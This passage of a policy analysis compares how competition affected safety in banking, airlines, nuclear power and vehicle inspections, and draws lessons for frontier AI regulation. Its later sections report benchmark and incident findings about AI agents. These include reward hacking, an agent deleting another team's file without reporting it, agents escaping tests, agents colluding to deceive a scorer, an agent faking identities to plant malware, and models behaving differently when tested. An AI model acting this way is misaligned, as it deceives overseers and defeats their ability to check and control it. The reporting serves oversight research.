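Researchers have tested these theories many times without settling the question. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová (2015) pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies. On average, the estimates showed little relation between competition and stability, though they varied with how each study defined the two terms. An average near zero does not rule out a U-shaped relation, since studies of concentrated markets and studies of crowded ones could find opposite effects that cancel out.

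Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism is specific to lending. An AI developer's customers do not become more dangerous because they pay more for its models. Keeley's argument applies to AI more easily. Investors in the leading AI developers expect large profits later, so a disaster that closed one of them would cost its owners a great deal. A weaker developer that is about to run out of money has much less to lose by releasing a model too early.

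Neither kind of company would bear all the harm from a catastrophe, and the same is true of banks. Deposit insurance protects most bank customers, so they have little reason to check whether their bank is safe. Much of the cost of a failure can fall on the insurance fund, taxpayers and the wider economy. Governments therefore supervise banks closely, which may help explain why competition has had no consistent effect on bank safety.

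### Airlines

Until 1978, a federal agency regulated American airlines' fares and routes. Congress then let the airlines compete on both, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. Many people feared that airlines would save money by neglecting maintenance or hiring less experienced pilots.

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, found little sign that airline deregulation made flying less safe. Flying had been getting safer for decades, so Rose estimated the trend in accidents per flight from 1955 to 1977 and extended it. Actual rates after deregulation followed the trend closely, but were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990.

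The causes of accidents also suggest that airlines did not neglect maintenance after deregulation. Between the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s, the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54%, while their rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. If they had been neglecting maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a larger share of accidents. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

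New airlines had a worse safety record. Rose cites Barnett and Higgins, who calculated a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight.

| Airlines | Period | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Established before deregulation | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| New | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

These figures imply that the new airlines operated about 5% of flights but accounted for about 40% of the risk. However, only three of the 19 new airlines had passenger deaths, in one accident each, so one crash more or less would have changed the group's rate considerably.

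Deregulation may also have saved lives on the roads, because lower fares led some people to fly instead of drive. One estimate put the saving at 1,700 lives a year. Rose thought this implausibly high, but even a fifth of it would exceed the number of passengers killed on US airlines in any year of the previous decade. Conversely, a costly AI safety law could reduce safety if it led customers to switch to cheaper models from less careful developers.

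#### Profits and accidents

Competition can affect safety by reducing profits, as Keeley argued for banks. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin reduces the chance that the accidents caused the low profits. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and changes in safety over time.

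Airlines with lower profits had more accidents. In Rose's later summary of the results, a profit margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The association was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. Among the very largest, higher profits were associated with more reports of incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious injury or damage. Rose suggests that large airlines could borrow more easily in a bad year, and that the public and the FAA may have watched them more closely.

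Whether deregulation made flying more dangerous also depends on how it affected profits, as Rose points out. But if the link between profits and accidents is causal, safety rules could cause some accidents by reducing profits. A duty that took 1.4% of an airline's revenue would raise its fatal accident rate by about 4%, and would have to prevent more accidents than that to be worthwhile. The well-funded AI challenger in the earlier example would spend 1.4% of its budget on compliance. A small developer under the full duties would spend a far larger share, and might cut voluntary safety work to save money.

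An airline's safety may depend on how close it is to its profit goal, as well as on how low its profits are. Madsen later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Brigham Young University, they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save on safety, since a small saving could be enough to reach it. AI developers may feel a similar temptation when they are close to overtaking a rival.

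Passengers suffer directly when an airline is careless, and crashes are public, so a dangerous airline can lose customers. But passengers cannot inspect an engine, and they rely on the FAA to do it. Deregulation left that supervision in place, so the airline record shows only how competition affects safety under a strong safety regulator.

### Nuclear plants

American electric utilities traditionally charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, so a utility lost little when one of its reactors was idle. Many states began to deregulate electricity in the late 1990s. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that utilities then sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices.

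*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales, to allow for national trends. Safety improved at the sold reactors, which had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more accidents. These safety events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

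Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because shutdowns had become expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour loses $1.44 million in revenue each day it is closed, and saves little on fuel. This incentive depends on a regulator that closes unsafe plants. It would also be weaker at a plant near the end of its life, because the owner would have few future profits to protect.

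The sales changed who owned the reactors as well as how they earned money. Most utilities had owned only one or two, but by 2012 the three largest companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can employ better specialists, and when it finds a fault in one reactor it can check the others. The improvement could therefore have come from consolidation, market prices or both. This case is not good evidence that more competitors make an industry safer, because the plants faced more market pressure while their ownership became more concentrated.

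The improvement may also be smaller than Hausman found. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of research on unplanned shutdowns. The estimated benefit became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results do not suggest that the sales made reactors more dangerous. An earlier study of American airlines and railways and the British nuclear industry also found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*.

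None of this measures meltdown risk directly. Hausman assumes that a plant with fewer small failures is also less likely to have a catastrophic one. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor, where a major accident often begins with an ordinary fault. It is less certain for AI, because a model that rarely makes mistakes for its customers could still help someone build a weapon.

### Vehicle inspections

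Customers of banks, airlines and nuclear plants generally want the company to be careful. A driver whose car needs an emissions test may want a lenient test instead, because a failed test means an expensive repair, while the pollution from a faulty car mostly harms other people.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Most stations also repaired cars, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year. A station could therefore lose far more by honestly failing a car than the $11 or $27 it earned from the test.

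The researchers counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles and controlled for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, or 0.07 points without these controls. On average 93% of cars passed, so one more competitor meant that roughly one in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed instead.

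Other results suggest that this was due to cheating rather than an innocent cause, such as better repairs in busy areas. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards. The rules for older cars allowed more self-checks to be incomplete, which made it easier for a mechanic to erase the record of a fault just before the test.

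Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations led the race to the bottom. Each additional competitor raised new stations' pass rates about four times as much as established stations' rates. But new stations with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones, by almost a percentage point. By the researchers' figures, new stations became more lenient than established ones only when they had more than four competitors nearby, and the average station had fewer than two.

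#### From one station to two

The effect in New York was small, especially compared with earlier estimates from several places that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) suggest that this is because most of the damage from competition happens when a monopoly gets its first rival, and New York's stations already had many rivals within driving distance.

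In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each town. Between 2015 and 2024 it let additional companies into 13 local markets. Researchers took cars more than ten years old and compared each car's results at the same established station before and after a new company arrived. They used towns with no new company as a control group.

The share of cars passing the full inspection rose nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, it rose 5 points from 90%, so stations failed half as many cars. The increase began about six months before the new company opened, perhaps because established stations wanted a reputation for leniency before their customers had a choice. Pass rates jumped when a market went from one company to two, and changed much less as more companies entered. The estimates were smaller and less precise when the researchers did not allow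 for a separate long-term trend at each station.

Chile did a lot to prevent cheating in vehicle inspections. Stations could not repair cars, so they lacked the main reason New York stations had to be lenient, and government agents made frequent unannounced visits. But the most severe realistic penalty was to end a company's contract, and in ten years the ministry did this only three times to companies that had issued certificates without an inspection.

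Inspections in Chile cover both pollution and roadworthiness, and stations became more lenient about both. In markets with a new competitor, the concentration of fine particles in the air rose by about 20%. This estimate is imprecise because only seven of the markets it covers gained a competitor. The effect was also no longer statistically significant after two years. Traffic accidents did not measurably increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learned about dangerous faults even if their cars passed, and either fixed them or drove more carefully. Drivers had much less reason to reduce their exhaust fumes, which mostly affect other people.

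Large manufacturers may respond to competition in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research by Chopra and colleagues that compared cars' emissions on the road with legal standards. Carmakers cheated more when competition was fierce, measured by their market share and the number of similar cars on sale.

### Which industry frontier AI most resembles

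| Industry | Who bears most of the harm | Can customers see the risk? | Supervision | Effect of competition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Insurance funds, taxpayers and the wider economy | Rarely, and insured customers have little reason to look | Close | Little overall, possibly U-shaped |
| Aviation | Passengers | Partly, after accidents | Close | No clear harm, but new airlines were riskier |
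| Nuclear power | People living nearby | No | Very close, with the power to close a plant | No clear harm from market prices, but ownership also consolidated |
| Vehicle emissions tests | The public | They often prefer a lenient test | Frequent checks, but cheating is hard to prove | Harmful, mainly when a monopoly gets a rival |

For ordinary product failures, such as bad advice or faulty code, frontier AI most resembles aviation, because the customer suffers the harm and can switch to another company. AI customers can probably judge ordinary reliability better than airline passengers can, since they use the product every day, while crashes are rare. The airline record therefore gives little reason to think that competition makes these failures worse. But AI has no equivalent of the FAA checking every company's work, and the record of new airlines suggests that customers should be more cautious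 with new developers.

When the risk is catastrophic harm to third parties, frontier AI looks more like vehicle emissions testing. Most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and those customers may not notice the risk. Some prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, just as some drivers prefer a lenient testing station. The resemblance is imperfect because a station loses nothing when a car it passed pollutes the air, while a developer might not survive a catastrophe its model caused.

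Even so, the inspection studies are weak support for letting safety rules reduce the number of AI developers. In Chile, nearly all the benefit of concentration came from having a single company. If AI followed the same pattern, going from five leading developers to four, or from three to two, would do little to reduce carelessness. Only a monopoly would reduce it substantially, and an AI monopoly would have far more power than a local inspection station.

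Nuclear power shows that supervision can matter more for safety than the number of competitors. An accident would mostly harm third parties, and electricity from a dangerous plant is the same as electricity from a safe one, so customers don't reward care. The owners still have a strong reason to avoid faults, because a regulator can close the plant and stop their income. Closing a typical reactor for one day costs more than $1 million, which is California's maximum fine for a violation by an AI developer. The nearest equivalent in AI is the government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in 2026. But a reactor's owner knows in advance what kind of fault leads to a closure, and an AI developer can prepare for such an order only if the law makes the grounds equally clear.

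The inspection studies apply most directly to the companies that will audit AI developers. They support the warning that evaluators would compete by offering the least demanding audits under Anthropic's draft bill. Barahona and colleagues propose assigning each driver to a station and making it costly to switch, which would let several companies operate without competing on leniency. A regulator could assign auditors to AI developers in the same way. In New York, competition did not corrupt the test for newer cars, which was hard to manipulate. This suggests a second remedy, which is to make AI tests hard to manipulate by requiring results that an outsider could check. Many of the current duties only require developers to describe what they do.

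## How the safety records of frontier developers compare

If a safety law drives some developers out of the market, its effect on risk depends partly on whether the developers that remain are more careful than those that leave. The leading companies do better than most of their rivals in recent tests and ratings, but their records are uneven, and the richest companies are not consistently the safest.

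### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models on 17 tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes the check on its work without doing the job properly, or reaches its goal by doing something it should not do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space but deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

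| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
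| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least out of the 20 tested. Small differences among the best performers may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too large for chance to explain.

Company size alone does not explain the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both come from the same company, with the same wealthy owner and competitors. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic's rate also fell, from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. A developer can apparently change its models' behaviour a great deal without any change in market structure.

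One good result is also weak evidence about a company's other models. Forkast reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

The ranking changes again for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The chance was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both open-weight models. Open-weight models did badly on both tests, but lack of money is not the only reason, because Nvidia could easily afford more safety work.

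### What a cheating rate leaves out

A cheating rate does not measure how much harm the cheating does, so an agent that deletes a colleague's file counts the same as one that attacks another company. The test also does not measure how well a developer protects its model weights or what it does with unreleased models.

Gray Swan measures some catastrophic risks separately. In its test of safeguards meant to stop models from helping with chemical weapons, single attempts to get around them succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. This difference matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon.

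Agents may also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that looks safe when working alone could therefore be much less safe in the large teams that companies now use.

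Some models can tell when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this has become more common and that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. A low score for harmful behavior might then mean that a model behaves well only when it expects someone to check.

Measured rates also depend on how hard researchers look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. When models were not warned against cheating, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved it, which is about 15% of all attempts. An earlier review by the American standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of attempts at tasks from the same benchmark. Newer models may cheat more, but closer inspection probably explains part of the gap. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool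 detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in a widely used set of computer tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This makes comparisons between models fairer, although an agent may still find a loophole that nobody planted.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating, which it defined as any action that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested, which came from OpenAI or Anthropic, cheated. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the results as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic did best in Gray Swan's test, but the institute did not test their rivals, so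 its results cannot show whether the two companies are better or worse than others.

The testers' independence is another concern. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that evaluators who work inside AI companies have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the quality of the science.

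### Ratings of companies' practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas. The experts judged the companies on 37 indicators against absolute standards, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The final scores are averages of the experts' grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

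| Company | Overall grade (score) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | D− |
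| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

The index mostly measures what companies publish and how they organise their safety work. Of the 37 indicators, 18 concern safety frameworks, governance or information sharing. The experts saw some test results, but the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use (eWEEK, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

Companies that publish safety frameworks do not always behave better than those that don't. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba has published one, yet both got a better grade for current harms than Meta, which has. A company with sound practices can also score lower because it publishes little. The experts relied on public material and an optional survey, so they had less evidence about secretive companies.

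Mistral, one of the smaller developers with low grades, has less capable models than the leading companies, so it may have less need for an elaborate plan against catastrophes. But the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral did poorly on safety benchmarks and that its leadership played down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral is based in the EU, so even a broad safety law does not guarantee a careful company. However, the index used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the European Commission began enforcing its rules for advanced models.

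Smaller developers can improve their safety records. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post on LessWrong, tracked risk scores for several families of models over a year. The GPT and Claude families scored consistently low, while scores for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen peaked early in some areas and then fell.

No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made their commitments depend on what competitors do.

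This is some of the more direct evidence of race pressure, although a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a reason to blame its rivals. It also suggests that the leading companies would still face that pressure if they were the only ones in the market, since they are one another's closest competitors. The lower-ranked companies may look more consistent only because they had promised less.

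### Incidents and reporting bias

The two companies whose models cheated least in Gray Swan's test have also had the year's best-known incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

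Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that on 5 August OpenAI disclosed two more escapes, including one in which an agent broke into a real website. The same day, the AI Security Institute revealed that an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos had faked identities to plant malware during one of the institute's own tests. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes the British findings as part of a growing problem of control.

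These incidents show that leading developers can fail seriously, but not that they fail more often than others. Suppose one company has 40 incidents in a year and finds and publishes 30. Another has 100, finds 10 and publishes five. The first looks six times worse, although it had fewer than half as many incidents. If it also ran 20 times as many agents, its true incident rate per agent would be one fiftieth of the second company's.

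Companies that cooperate with outsiders also create more evidence against themselves. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR examined 44 incidents for a report in May 2026, and four companies took part, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers did not, so they have no comparable record. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its findings, so the public may soon learn of more problems at Anthropic even if the company becomes safer.

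The developer involved in an incident is not always the first to disclose it. Hugging Face reported the July attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, outsiders might have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them. The incident reports that state laws now require could reduce this bias, but mainly for the few companies those laws cover.

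Reports from users have a different bias, because a popular product would attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same failure rate. Counting complaints by company would therefore make the largest suppliers look worst. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe, but nobody has verified the complaints.

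### Size, market position and competitive pressure

Market position predicts safety scores better than company size does. The three market leaders took the top three places in the AI Safety Index, which would have a 1 in 84 chance of happening if rank were unrelated to market position. Meta and Alibaba, both far more profitable than Anthropic or OpenAI, scored much lower.

It is unclear whether leading the market makes a company safer. A leader can afford more safety staff, but its founders may also have cared more about safety from the start, or customers may have chosen it because its models were reliable. Regulators and journalists also watch leaders more closely, which gives leaders a reason to publish the documents that earn good grades. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with only nine companies, which differ in country, owners, products and openness. Testing 20 models does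 not solve the problem, because models from one company share much of their training and are not independent cases.

The records also don't show clearly whether competitive pressure affects safety. xAI trails the leaders and did badly in both comparisons, which fits the experimental finding that people who fall behind take more risks. But a Google model did even worse than xAI's in the cheating test, and OpenAI's agents caused the July attack while the company was among the leaders.

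The results give some support to the idea that removing weaker developers could make AI use safer. Suppose a small developer's agents carry out 1 million tasks a month and cheat on 40% of them, while a leader's agents carry out 100 million and cheat on 1%. The leader's agents cheat on more tasks in total, 1 million compared with 400,000. But if the small developer closed and its customers moved to the leader, the number of their tasks affected by cheating would fall from 400,000 to 10,000. There might be no such benefit if the small developer had published its model's weights, because customers could keep using the old model.

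This example concerns only which companies remain. The safety records cannot show whether a company becomes more careful when it has fewer rivals, because all nine companies compete in much the same market at the same time. The study of vehicle inspections in Chile could compare towns that gained a competitor with towns that did not, but frontier AI has no such control group. Comparing safety records over time would be unreliable because models and safety methods change quickly.
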